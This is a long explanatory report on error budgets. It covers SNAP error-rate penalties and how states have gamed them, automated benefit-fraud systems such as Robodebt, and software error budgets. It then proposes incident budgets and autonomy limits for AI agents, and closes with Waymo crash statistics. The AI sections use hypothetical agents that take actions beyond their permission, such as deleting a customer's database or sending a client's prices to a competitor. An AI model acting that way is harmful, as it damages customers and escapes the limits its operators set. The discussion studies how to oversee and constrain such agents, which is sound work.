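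The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, paid out $95.8 billion in the year to September 2025. The federal government pays for the benefits, but the states decide who gets them and how much. From October 2027, a law passed in July 2025 will impose very large penalties on states with high error rates by making them pay part of the cost of benefits themselves.

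### How SNAP measures errors

Each state draws a random sample of the households that receive SNAP, and its reviewers work out what each household should have received. Federal reviewers then recheck about a third of these cases, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) adjusts the state's rate for any differences. In fiscal 2023 the states reviewed 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households, according to Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*. The result is a rate by value:

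payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ benefits paid

The reviewers ignore monthly errors of $58 or less for eligible households. *Food Stamp Program Integrity Measures Will Lower Costs for States* (Terryberry, 2025) cites an official analysis of 2013 data in which errors below the tolerance made up 38% of misspent benefits.

USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of that rate and underpayments 1.33. Adding the two gives a reasonable measure of accuracy but a poor measure of money lost, because underpayments save the government money. Most errors are honest mistakes, and state agencies were responsible for more than half of the dollars overpaid in fiscal 2023.

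### What the penalties reward

A state with an error rate below 6% will continue to pay nothing towards benefits. Above that, it will pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits it issues, depending on its rate. But a state can delay paying if its rate multiplied by 1.5 is at least 20%, which means a rate of about 13.3% or higher (FFIS, 2025). Congress reportedly added the delay to win the votes of Alaska's senators, whose state has the highest error rate in the country.

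The table shows what a state that issues $1 billion of benefits a year would owe.

| Measured error rate | Errors counted | Annual bill, fiscal 2028 and 2029 | Annual bill from fiscal 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | $59m | $0 | $0 |
| 6.1% | $61m | $50m | $50m |
| 7.9% | $79m | $50m | $50m |
| 8.1% | $81m | $100m | $100m |
| 9.9% | $99m | $100m | $100m |
| 10.1% | $101m | $150m | $150m |
| 13.3% | $133m | $150m | $150m |
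| 13.4% | $134m | $0 | $150m |

A state at 6.1% can save $50 million a year by eliminating $2 million of errors, so it has a reason to spend up to $25 for each dollar of error it removes. At 5.9% it has no financial reason to improve, except to protect itself against a bad year. Nebraska was at 5.9% in fiscal 2025, and a rise of a tenth of a point would cost it roughly $20 million.

A state pays the same amount at any error rate between 10% and 13.3%, so cutting its rate from 13.3% to 10.1% would prevent $32 million of errors without reducing what it pays.

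The incentive reverses at the highest error rates. A state at 13.3% would owe nothing instead of $150 million if it made $1 million more in errors. The state can choose whether its bill for fiscal 2028 is based on its 2025 or 2026 error rate, but the bill for 2029 depends on the 2026 rate alone. A high enough rate in 2026 therefore brings a delay in both years, worth up to $300 million to this state.

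A state that lowers its rate can owe money when a state with a higher rate does not. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year, more than any other state. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that it could owe about $100 million for fiscal 2028, while Oregon, at 14.14%, owes nothing that year. If Oregon's rate had fallen by 0.82 points in 2026, it would owe about $250 million for 2029.

No state can safely plan to raise its error rate, because deliberately paying the wrong amount is illegal and the state would owe the full 15% if its rate fell short of the threshold. A state above the threshold is more likely to postpone its improvements.

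Chance also has a large effect on what a state owes. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a typical state's rate has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points in either direction, wider than the two-point bands that determine the bill. If the new rules had applied to fiscal 2023, Montana would have had about a 52% chance of owing 5% of its benefits and a 48% chance of owing nothing. With a typical margin of error, a state would need a true rate of about 3.8% to be nearly certain of measuring below 6%.

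*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) finds that states' rates in fiscal 2024 explained 76% of the variation between states' rates in 2025. Bauer and Schanzenbach's claim that one year's rate is a poor predictor of the next therefore seems too strong. Chance is mainly a problem for states near a threshold, but many states are near one.

### Paying a little too much, or turning people away

The formula also gives states a less obvious incentive to overpay slightly. Small overpayments don't count as errors, but they increase the total benefits that the errors are divided by. Corinth shows that a state usually gets its lowest possible error rate by overpaying each eligible household by exactly $58 a month.

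Suppose a state pays $1 billion in benefits and has $61 million of counted errors, a rate of 6.1%. If it overpaid households by another $20 million in amounts too small to count, the rate would fall to 5.98% ($61 million ÷ $1.02 billion). A household that receives $300 a month would get about $6 extra. The federal government would lose $20 million and the state would avoid a $50 million bill. Doing this on purpose would be illegal, but a state could come close by resolving every doubtful case in the claimant's favour. Dividing the counted errors by the benefits that households should have received would remove the incentive.

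The rate also leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly refuses. Bergh and Rosenbaum warn that this encourages states to make SNAP harder to get. Corinth replies that refusing people can raise the rate too, because enrolling a household lowers the state's rate whenever:

expected error for the household ÷ its benefit < the state's current error rate

If a state's error rate is 10%, enrolling a pensioner with a $300 benefit and an expected error of $10 lowers the rate, while enrolling a waiter with irregular hours, a $200 benefit and an expected error of $40 raises it. The formula therefore gives states a reason to enroll people with simple finances and avoid those whose income is hard to verify, many of whom are just as poor.

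SNAP caseloads fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and in Arizona they halved. The state had laid off hundreds of staff who assessed claims and then demanded much more paperwork from applicants. Some applicants said they had to provide a statement, signed by someone else, that they lived alone. Arizona has since dropped the rule that applicants must always prove who lives with them.

Corinth tested whether caseloads fell most in the states with the most to gain from a lower error rate. They fell by 10.3% in those states, or 9.0% without Arizona, compared with 7.0% in states with error rates already below 6% and 7.2% in states with rates above 13.33%. The differences weren't statistically significant. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that states cut caseloads to avoid penalties. But the test can't detect a change that happened in every state, and every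 state has a reason to change because it could have to pay by 2030. The same law also tightened work requirements and removed some refugees from the programme, so nobody can yet say how much of the fall comes from the penalties.

### How states biased their samples

States have manipulated their error rates before, for far less money. The USDA Office of Inspector General reported in 2015 that the department had paid more than $220 million since 2004 in bonuses to states with low or improving error rates, and had imposed almost $27 million in penalties. Because the states did the first review themselves, they could earn a bonus by finding fewer errors.

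The inspector general visited eight states, and all of them had used private consultants, error-review committees, or both to remove errors from the sample. A case was re-examined only if the first review had found an error. This can only lower the rate, whereas an honest second review of every case would correct mistakes in both directions. Random sampling doesn't prevent this bias, which enters after the state has drawn the sample.

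In one case, a reviewer found an overpayment of $164. The consultant suggested averaging the family's child support over a longer period than usual and asking about childcare costs the family had never reported. The error shrank to $84. One state sent 53 error cases to its committee. The committee reduced or removed the error in 16 of them, and the state's rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%.

Reported error rates in seven of the states fell by an average of 55% between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell 85% in two years, from 7.38% to 1.11%. The agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had looked at very few cases and hadn't ruled out other causes. The auditors replied that they had chosen the cases at random and had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden falls. Other reforms may have contributed a little,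 but better administration is unlikely to explain a fall as large as Wisconsin's.

Legal settlements followed. In 2017 Virginia agreed to pay $7.15 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. The state admitted that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct, and that managers had told reviewers who couldn't do so to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Staff who objected said their manager had threatened to fire them. Wisconsin paid nearly $7 million, and Florida agreed to pay $17.5 million, according to Florida Trend's *State to pay $17.5 million for improper reporting of SNAP benefits*. Louisiana's agency was the fifth state agency to settle, for more than $3.9 million, according to the Department of Justice. The consultant also paid the Department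 of Justice $751,571.

The damage to the statistics lasted longer. In *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, USDA says it found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and couldn't calculate a national rate for fiscal 2015. It published none for 2016 either, and it suspended the reporting rules during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, so there was no proper national rate for four of the seven years from 2015 to 2021.

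The last rate before the gap was 3.66%, in fiscal 2014. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that seven of the eight states with the lowest rates that year had been clients of the same consulting firm. Between 2017 and 2019 the national rate averaged 6.6%. Some of that increase must come from states measuring more honestly, so the published figures can't show whether the states' work got worse, or by how much.

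### When automated systems accuse honest people

An agency under pressure to recover money can also make too many accusations. Australia's government counted on large budget savings from Robodebt, the automated scheme it ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

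Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The department would tell her she had a debt unless she could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some may have owed money, but averaging couldn't establish that. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices,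 and concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. By then the scheme had cost the government about A$565 million more than it had saved.

In the Netherlands, most of the harm came from the size of the penalty. After news reports in 2013 about organised benefit fraud, politicians demanded a tougher approach, and the tax authority pursued parents who claimed childcare benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 in a year but couldn't prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share could have to repay the full €10,000. The authority also used a risk-scoring model whose inputs included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection regulator found this discriminatory and fined the authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

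Early estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised well over 30,000 as victims. Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000 in compensation. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let a computer system decide that people had committed fraud. The system, which started in October 2013, compared claimants' records with employers' and treated differences as suspicious. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period when the person had worked only part of the time. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated anyone who didn't reply as guilty. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

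The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and reversed 20,965 (93%). It also reversed about 44% of the cases in which staff had played some part. Human review helped, but wrongly accusing nearly half the people investigated is still a serious problem.

A loss rate would not have measured any of this harm. Robodebt's A$1.76 billion would have counted as overpayments detected, and Michigan's fines went into a fund that the agency could spend on its own costs. The fund grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million in five years.

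The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has been more careful with its model for checking requests for Universal Credit advances. Staff review every request the model flags. The National Audit Office reports that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud risk as random selection. If 5% of all requests were fraudulent, about 15% of those the model flagged would be, and the other 85% would come from honest people.

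The model may have biases beyond over-referring older claimants and non-UK nationals. The department could test for bias only by age, because it lacked data on the other eight characteristics that equality law protects, so it doesn't know whether the model also treats disabled people or ethnic minorities unfairly. The department concluded that it was reasonable to keep using the model, although it saved only an estimated £4.4 million in about three years, roughly 0.1% of what the department's counter-fraud work saved over the same period.

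### Purchases that banks wrongly decline

Payment firms make the same mistake when they decline an honest purchase. Neither Visa's ratio nor Europe's fraud rate includes these declines, so a firm can lower both by refusing more customers.

Good figures on wrongly declined purchases are scarce because nobody follows up on most declines. The consultancy Javelin estimated in 2015 that Americans had $118 billion of purchases wrongly declined in a year, about 13 times the losses from card fraud. The comparison exaggerates the harm, since many shoppers pay with another card. *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) gives more useful industry estimates: only about one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and about one customer in six has a valid payment declined each year.

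These two figures are roughly consistent. About 0.015% of European card payments are fraudulent. If banks stop as many frauds as they miss, and decline four honest payments for each fraud they stop, they wrongly decline 0.06% of payments. A customer who pays by card 300 times a year would then have about a one-in-six chance of at least one wrongful decline. The share of fraud that banks stop is a guess, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that honest customers experience wrongful declines several times as often as fraud.

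Banks can reduce these mistakes without accepting more fraud. Wedge and colleagues tested a model on 1.85 million payments from a large bank. It used more information about each card's past use and produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system.

### The case for penalties

Institutions would not necessarily do better without penalties. States decide who receives SNAP but have never paid for the benefits, so they have had little financial reason to prevent errors. The national payment error rate was above 6% before the pandemic and 10.62% in fiscal 2025. AEI's *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt, But Necessary Tool* (2026) argues that delaying the new charges would not address the causes of these errors. *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (Rachidi, 2026) adds that improper payments harm poor households most, because they usually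 have to repay overpayments even when the state made the mistake.

The penalties states faced during those years were weak. Under rules in force since 2002, a state is liable only if the lower end of its margin of error is above 105% of the national rate for two years in a row. This protects states from being penalized for bad luck, but because the standard moves with the national average, states can all get worse together without any of them paying more. This is a good argument for a fixed standard and a larger penalty.

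It's too early to know whether the new charges work. Nearly a quarter of states cut their error rates by at least a percentage point in fiscal 2025, but the law passed with less than three months of that year left. APHSA (2026), which represents state agencies, says many are now investing in training and technology. In its survey of 39 states, four said they might have to suspend or leave SNAP. The law makes improvement harder by cutting the federal share of administrative costs from 50% to 25%, leaving states less money to hire the people who prevent errors.

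Congress may delay the charges for every state until fiscal 2030. The leaders of its agriculture committees unveiled a bill on 6 December 2026 that would do this, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026), but it hasn't passed. Delathe charges for every state would at least stop states from gaining by keeping their error rates above 13.3%.

### How to make a penalty harder to game

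Congress could remove the cliffs but keep the pressure on states by making the charge rise steadily from nothing at an error rate of 6% to 15% of benefits at 10%. For a state that issues $1 billion of benefits, each tenth of a point would then cost $3.75 million. Moving from 5.9% to 6.1% would cost $3.75 million instead of $50 million, and a state at 9% would gain by getting to 8.5%. Sampling error would still affect the charge. Basing the charge on a three-year average would reduce the typical margin of error from about 2.2 points to 1.3, but states would wait longer to benefit from their improvements.

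The rate should also include benefits that the state wrongly refuses to eligible people. USDA already measures these errors separately, but without comparable penalties. If a state had $59 million of counted errors and had wrongly refused another $30 million of benefits, including both would raise its rate from 5.9% to about 8.9%, and the state could no longer avoid the charge by refusing eligible people. Fraud investigators could similarly recheck a random sample of accusations and publish the share that were wrong. In Michigan, even a few dozen rechecks in the first months would probably have exposed the problem.

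Whoever pays the penalty shouldn't measure the rate. An expert panel recommended in 1987 that federal staff take over the SNAP reviews from the states, and in 2015 the inspector general urged the department to consider the idea again. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that all the reviews cost about $100 million a year, far less than the roughly $9 billion that states could owe for fiscal 2028. But the new law gives the federal government an interest in the result too, because a higher error rate moves costs from its budget to the states'. An independent third party, which the inspector general also suggested, now looks like the better choice.

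## How do error budgets work in software, and what would one for AI contain?

A software team with an error budget can check every day how much of its allowance is left, and it agrees in advance what to do when the allowance runs out. States, by contrast, learn their SNAP error rates once a year, and the resulting bills arrive years later.

### Google's method

The team starts by choosing an indicator, a number that measures how well the service is working. Google recommends dividing good events by all events, such as successful page requests by all page requests. The result depends partly on where the team measures. A server's log doesn't include requests that never reached the server, so a team that relies on it will miss some of the failures users notice.

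Next, the team sets a service level objective for the indicator. Without better information, it can start from recent performance. In one of Google's examples, the servers behind a mobile game answered 97.123% of 3,663,253 requests over four weeks, and the team rounded this down to an objective of 97%. Because such an objective is based on past performance rather than users' needs, Google treats it as a first draft.

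The error budget is whatever the objective leaves over:

error budget = (100% − objective) × total requests or total time

The game's error budget allows its servers to fail 109,897 requests in four weeks. A service that aims to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. A Google speaker gives the same monthly figure in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*.

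The team then tracks how fast it uses the budget. If it has used 60% after ten days of a 30-day period, it will run out on about day 17 at that rate. Google prefers a rolling four-week period to a calendar month. With a calendar month, a service that failed badly on the 31st would get a fresh budget the next day.

Tracking also shows which problems to fix first. In the game example, a faulty release causes 14,066 errors and uses 13% of the budget, while a database failure causes 72,000 and uses 65%. But the company has two or three faulty releases a year and has had only one database failure in five years. Over time, faulty releases use about twice as much of the budget, so improving releases comes first.

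Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team that has used up its budget freezes all releases except security fixes and fixes for top-priority problems until the service is back within its objective. Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, so a freeze removes the most likely source of further failures. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must investigate it and fix the underlying cause. The team can keep working on new features if the cause was outside its control, such as a company-wide network fault.

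The product manager, the developers, and the engineers who keep the service running must all accept the objective. The developers must agree to reduce risk when the budget runs out, and the engineers must agree that they can meet the objective without exhausting themselves. Those engineers usually enforce the stop on releases. At Google Cloud, they first respond to automatic alerts, then ask the developers for help, and finally block releases if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause. Under Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles any dispute about the calculation or the response.

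### Do teams really stop?

There is little direct evidence, and most of it points to something milder than a release freeze. McCoy and Forsgren (2020) surveyed 572 professionals for *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* and found that 46% used service level objectives. Among those users, 90% took some action after missing an objective. The most common response was internal action without disciplinary action, which could mean anything from a meeting to a release freeze. About 12% had set their strictest objective at 100%, which leaves no error budget.

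A more recent survey, Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), found that 24% of teams used objectives or error budgets to detect or reduce performance problems, while 67% used dashboards or alerts. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show that objectives have become less popular.

GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* shows how one software company softened the rule. Each product group has an objective of 99.95%, which allows about 20 minutes of failure every 28 days. A group that exceeds its budget must commit to improving reliability and treat new features as "secondary". The company "may" restrict the group's feature work further only after three months in a row over budget. Groups can also get exceptions for business reasons. One has a temporary objective of 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes, more than four times the normal budget. But GitLab publishes the exception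 with a reason and a review date, so other teams can at least see who has been excused.

Alex Hidalgo, a former Google engineer who wrote a book on service level objectives, thinks Google's early books put too much emphasis on stopping feature work. On Google's podcast, in *The One With SLOs*, he said "that's not how things work in the real world", partly because some teams don't own the code that is failing. He would use the budget mainly to inform decisions. His colleague Brian Singer added that objectives imposed on a team tend to become a box-ticking exercise, and that some companies reject objectives because they don't think they could follow a rule to freeze feature work.

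Both men work for Nobl9, which sells software for managing objectives, so they have a commercial reason to play down a rule that puts customers off. They have also watched many companies try it, and GitLab's policy fits their account.

Freezes can also cause problems. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and some will almost inevitably break the service when releases resume. A manager may therefore have a good reason to end a freeze early. An operator that writes an incident budget for AI should choose a consequence for overruns that it is willing to carry out, or it will soon be granting exceptions.

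### What would an AI version need?

Suppose a company runs AI agents that book meetings, send messages and update records for its business customers. The agents complete 2,000,000 tasks a month. An incident budget would need at least seven parts:

| Part | What the company must decide | Possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whether to count requests, tasks or people harmed | Tasks, plus people harmed in serious cases |
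| Definition of failure | Which results count as flawed | A wrong entry, booking or message, or any action the agent had no permission to take |
| Severity tiers | How to group failures by harm | Minor, serious and severe |
| Period | How long each allowance lasts | A rolling 30 days |
| Detection method | How it will find failures | Automatic checks, complaints and a random audit |
| Owner | Who answers for the budget | A named head of operations |
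| Consequence | What happens when an allowance runs out | The agent loses permission to act alone |

The number of failures a budget allows depends on the unit it counts. With an objective of 99.95% of tasks, the company may have 1,000 flawed tasks a month. If it applied the 99.95% to steps instead, and each task took 20 steps and was spoiled by any flawed one, only about 99% of tasks would be free of flaws. The company could then have nearly 20,000 flawed tasks a month and still meet its objective. Counting tasks can also understate the harm, since an agent that sends the wrong price to 5,000 people has failed at only one task.

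The size of the budget also depends on volume. A small firm with 2,000 tasks a month and the same objective would have a budget of one flawed task, so one chance error would use it up. The firm would need a longer period or a looser objective.

Someone or something also has to judge how bad each failure was. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to read a record of everything the agent did and score each error from 0 to 10. The model's instructions list "wrong output" as an example of low severity and rate limits (caps on how often software can use a service) as an example of medium severity. That may suit an engineer comparing agents, but a wrong output could be a wrong dose of medicine. An operator would have to rewrite the scale around the harms its customers could suffer.

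### Why can't a deleted database count as one error?

Suppose the agents put the wrong date on 900 meeting invitations in a month and delete one customer's database. If every flawed task counts equally, they have 901, which is within the budget of 1,000. They would have exceeded the budget if they had written 1,001 wrong dates and deleted nothing.

If a wrong date costs $5 to correct and the lost database costs $200,000, the deletion does as much damage as 40,000 wrong dates, or 40 months of the whole allowance.

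The company could give each failure a weight. But if a deletion counts as three wrong dates, the budget has room for 333 deletions a month. If it counts as 40,000, a single deletion exceeds the budget, and the weight is just a complicated way of writing zero. Separate allowances are easier to understand:

| Tier | Example | Allowance per 30 days | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong date on an invitation | 1,000 | Staff approve the kind of task with the most errors |
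| Serious | A message with a client's prices sent to a competitor | 5 | Staff approve all outgoing messages |
| Severe | A deleted database | 0 | Agents lose permission to change records until the company has found the cause |

Even with an allowance of zero, the company should expect an occasional deletion. If the true risk is one in every 10 million tasks, it has about an 18% chance of at least one deletion in any month, and it would have to stop its agents roughly twice a year. If it can't accept that, it needs to lower the risk, for instance by keeping backups and requiring a person to approve every deletion.

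A budget can also be set in money. *Risk Decomposition*, a page on the Delegation Risk Framework website, multiplies the probability of each failure by the damage it would do. In its illustrative figures, an agent that installs new software has a 4.9% chance of installing faulty code, which would cost $20,000, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 million security breach. The expected losses are $980 and $100. This method works well for comparing everyday failures, but it makes the breach look like the smaller problem even for a firm that a $1 million loss would bankrupt.

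### What should happen when the budget runs out?

A release freeze works less well for AI than for ordinary software. If the agents' mistakes come from the model they already use, stopping releases won't remove them and may delay the fix. A company that rents its model from a developer also may not control when the model changes. Hidalgo raises the same objection about teams that don't own the failing code.

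It usually makes more sense to limit what the agent can do, much as European payment firms lose permission to skip security checks on larger payments when their fraud rates stay too high. But then people have to do the checking. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which discusses AI agents that write software, treats human attention as a separate budget alongside money and risk. It suggests choosing the plan with the highest value after subtracting money, risk and attention, each weighted as the organisation chooses. The idea is only conceptual, but attention can easily run short. If staff had to approve 5% of the 2,000,000 tasks at five minutes each, the company would need more than 50 full-time reviewers. Without them, it would have to stop those tasks or let staff approve them unread.

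Having very few failures can also cause problems. McCoy and Forsgren describe Chubby, an internal Google system that failed so rarely that other teams built services that couldn't work without it. Google now takes Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when real failures haven't lowered its availability to its objective. A company using AI could slip known errors into the work its reviewers check to find out whether they still notice, though it couldn't do real damage, such as deleting a customer's database, to keep them alert.

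### How many failures should each use allow?

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes actual numbers. The limit depends on what the AI system is for:

| Type of use | Examples | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Document summaries | 20 |
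| Experimental | Research prototypes | 100 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The share of the budget used is:

budget used = weighted failures ÷ (requests ÷ 1,000) ÷ limit

In the paper's example, a credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high-severity failure, a weighted total of 5. The calculation is 5 ÷ 100 ÷ 1, so the system has used 5% of its budget. But Bajaj's table gives 50% and puts the system in "warning" status. Neither figure is a warning under the paper's own bands, where 5% is "healthy", 50% is "elevated" and warnings start at 80%. The table's figure for a chatbot, 0.16%, does follow the formula, so the credit figure is probably a slip.

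The arithmetic slip hides a weakness in the proposal. Bajaj uses the credit example to show that severity weights make two bad failures stand out, but with the right arithmetic those failures use little of the budget. The system could have 33 critical failures in a month, each perhaps a wrongly refused loan, and still be within its limit. For the company with 2,000,000 tasks, the customer-facing limit would allow 3,333 deleted databases a month. A critical failure counts only six times as much as a trivial one, which is far too little when the harms differ by a factor of thousands.

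Bajaj says the limits reflect regulated practice, and in particular that a 0.1% rate of undetected failures is consistent with the Basel rules for banks and the UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty. The citations don't establish this. For the Basel claim, Bajaj cites a different law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which concerns how financial firms cope with computer failures. Bajaj takes the category of high-risk uses from the EU's AI Act, but quotes no failure rate from it or any other rule, and gives no derivation for the limits of 5, 20 and 100. The formula also counts observed failures, so it can't show whether the rate of undetected ones is below 0.1%. By the paper's own count, 19 of 36 public incidents set off no alert.

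The four limits are therefore best read as one engineer's suggestions. The proposed order of work is more useful. Legal, compliance, product and technical staff agree on the type of use before anyone picks a model, so they can't simply set the tolerance to match the model they already have. The paper labels a system "breached" but doesn't specify what the operator must then do. Bajaj has published code for the calculation, but the worked figures are illustrative, and the paper reports no results from an operator that has used the limits.

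### Should agents earn their autonomy?

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) does specify what happens as the budget is used up. It adapts Google's error budget by counting decisions instead of requests. Ordinary technical failures use up the budget, and so do policy breaches, cost overruns, actions outside the agent's remit and actions based on invented facts. The operator lets the agent do more alone while plenty of the budget is left, and moves it towards human review as the budget shrinks.

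The paper leaves the exact schedule open, requiring only that a larger remaining budget never means less freedom. The company in the example might let its agents act alone while more than half of the 1,000 failures remain, require approval for outgoing messages below that, and require approval for every action once only 100 remain. This gradual schedule avoids the sudden jumps in Visa's fees and the SNAP penalties.

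The formula has no severity weights, so a cost overrun uses as much of the budget as a serious breach of policy. The budget also grows with the number of decisions, so an operator could double it by recording each task as two decisions, or give an agent thousands of easy tasks to allow more mistakes on hard ones.

Human review can also lead a company to restore an agent's freedom before anyone has fixed the agent. Suppose the agents get 1,600 of their 2,000,000 tasks wrong, against an allowance of 1,000. Staff begin reviewing their work and catch three-quarters of the errors, so only 400 reach customers. If the company counts just those 400, it will appear to be within budget and restore the agents' freedom, and 1,600 errors will reach customers again. The company should also count the mistakes its reviewers catch. It could also wait for a full quarter within budget before restoring any freedom,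 as the European payments rule requires.

This proposal is the closest of the three to practice. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms behind their framework at a very large company. However, their three empirical studies cover published agent failures, the tools on the market and the maturity of public deployments. None compares agents with and without an autonomy budget, so the claim that budgets reduce failures rests on the team's experience.

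### Can a budget be divided by cause?

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the allowance by the source of the risk instead of by the severity of the harm. They define risk as expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by the damage it does, and split the total between a system's data, its hardware and its model:

total budget = data budget + hardware budget + model budget

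Suppose an operator accepts $10,000 of expected harm a month and allots $4,000 to data, $1,000 to hardware and $5,000 to the model. If the estimated harm is $2,000 from data, $500 from hardware and $7,000 from the model, the total of $9,500 is within budget even though the model is $2,000 over its share. With separate allotments, the operator can see where to intervene, perhaps by switching to another model or restricting the current one.

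Nobody can observe the three risks directly, so CENTRY, a statistical model, infers them from the system's inputs and actions, optionally with help from past cases in which investigators established the cause. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each component contributed. They also call the three-way split a first approximation, since it leaves out human oversight and the tools an agent can use. Those omissions matter a lot in the case of the deleted database, where the most likely mistake was giving the agent permission to delete it.

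The method also needs someone to put a value on each harm and choose the total budget before it can start. Its guarantees of staying within budget depend on well-calibrated estimates and an effective way to intervene. Banerjee and Raju support the design with proofs and an illustrative example, so for now it is a proposal for managing a budget.

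## Which deployed AI systems already run under something like a budget?

An incident budget needs a numerical limit, a way to measure failures and a consequence for exceeding the limit. Driverless car failures are well measured, and one company has faced a serious consequence, but no public limit sets the level of failure that triggers one. Some insurance contracts for AI have all three parts. Purchases by AI agents fall under limits that card networks wrote for merchants, and chatbots that answer voters' questions have no stated limit.

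### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, it reports a 95% reduction.

Waymo estimates the human rate from police records of crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It then raises the injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the figure for crashes in which an airbag goes off, and its rate for those is also 82% lower.

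Whether Waymo would have stayed within a budget depends on how far below the human rate the budget is set and on how severe a crash must be to count. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance. They had about 182, or 18% of a budget set at that rate. But *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. A budget of a tenth of the human rate would have allowed about 102 injury crashes, and Waymo would have exceeded it by 80. For serious crashes, a tenth of the human rate is about six, and Waymo had about three.

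Waymo uses its own criteria to decide whether each new version of its software is safe enough to release. It checks those decisions afterwards against the crash record, but doesn't use the comparison as a limit.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

The average human driver is a low standard in some ways, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a partial comparison using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

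Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, have reached a similar result for injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though on few miles.

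The researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and a stricter or looser reading would have changed the result. Until a rule change in 2025, driverless car companies had to report minor scrapes that most people wouldn't mention to the police, so the researchers counted only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined across several companies. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage. A regulator that wanted to set a crash budget for the whole industry would first have to require mileage figures from every company.

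The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes another limitation of the study, that driverless cars often travel empty, so they have fewer people in them who could be hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and airbags go off whether or not the car has a passenger.

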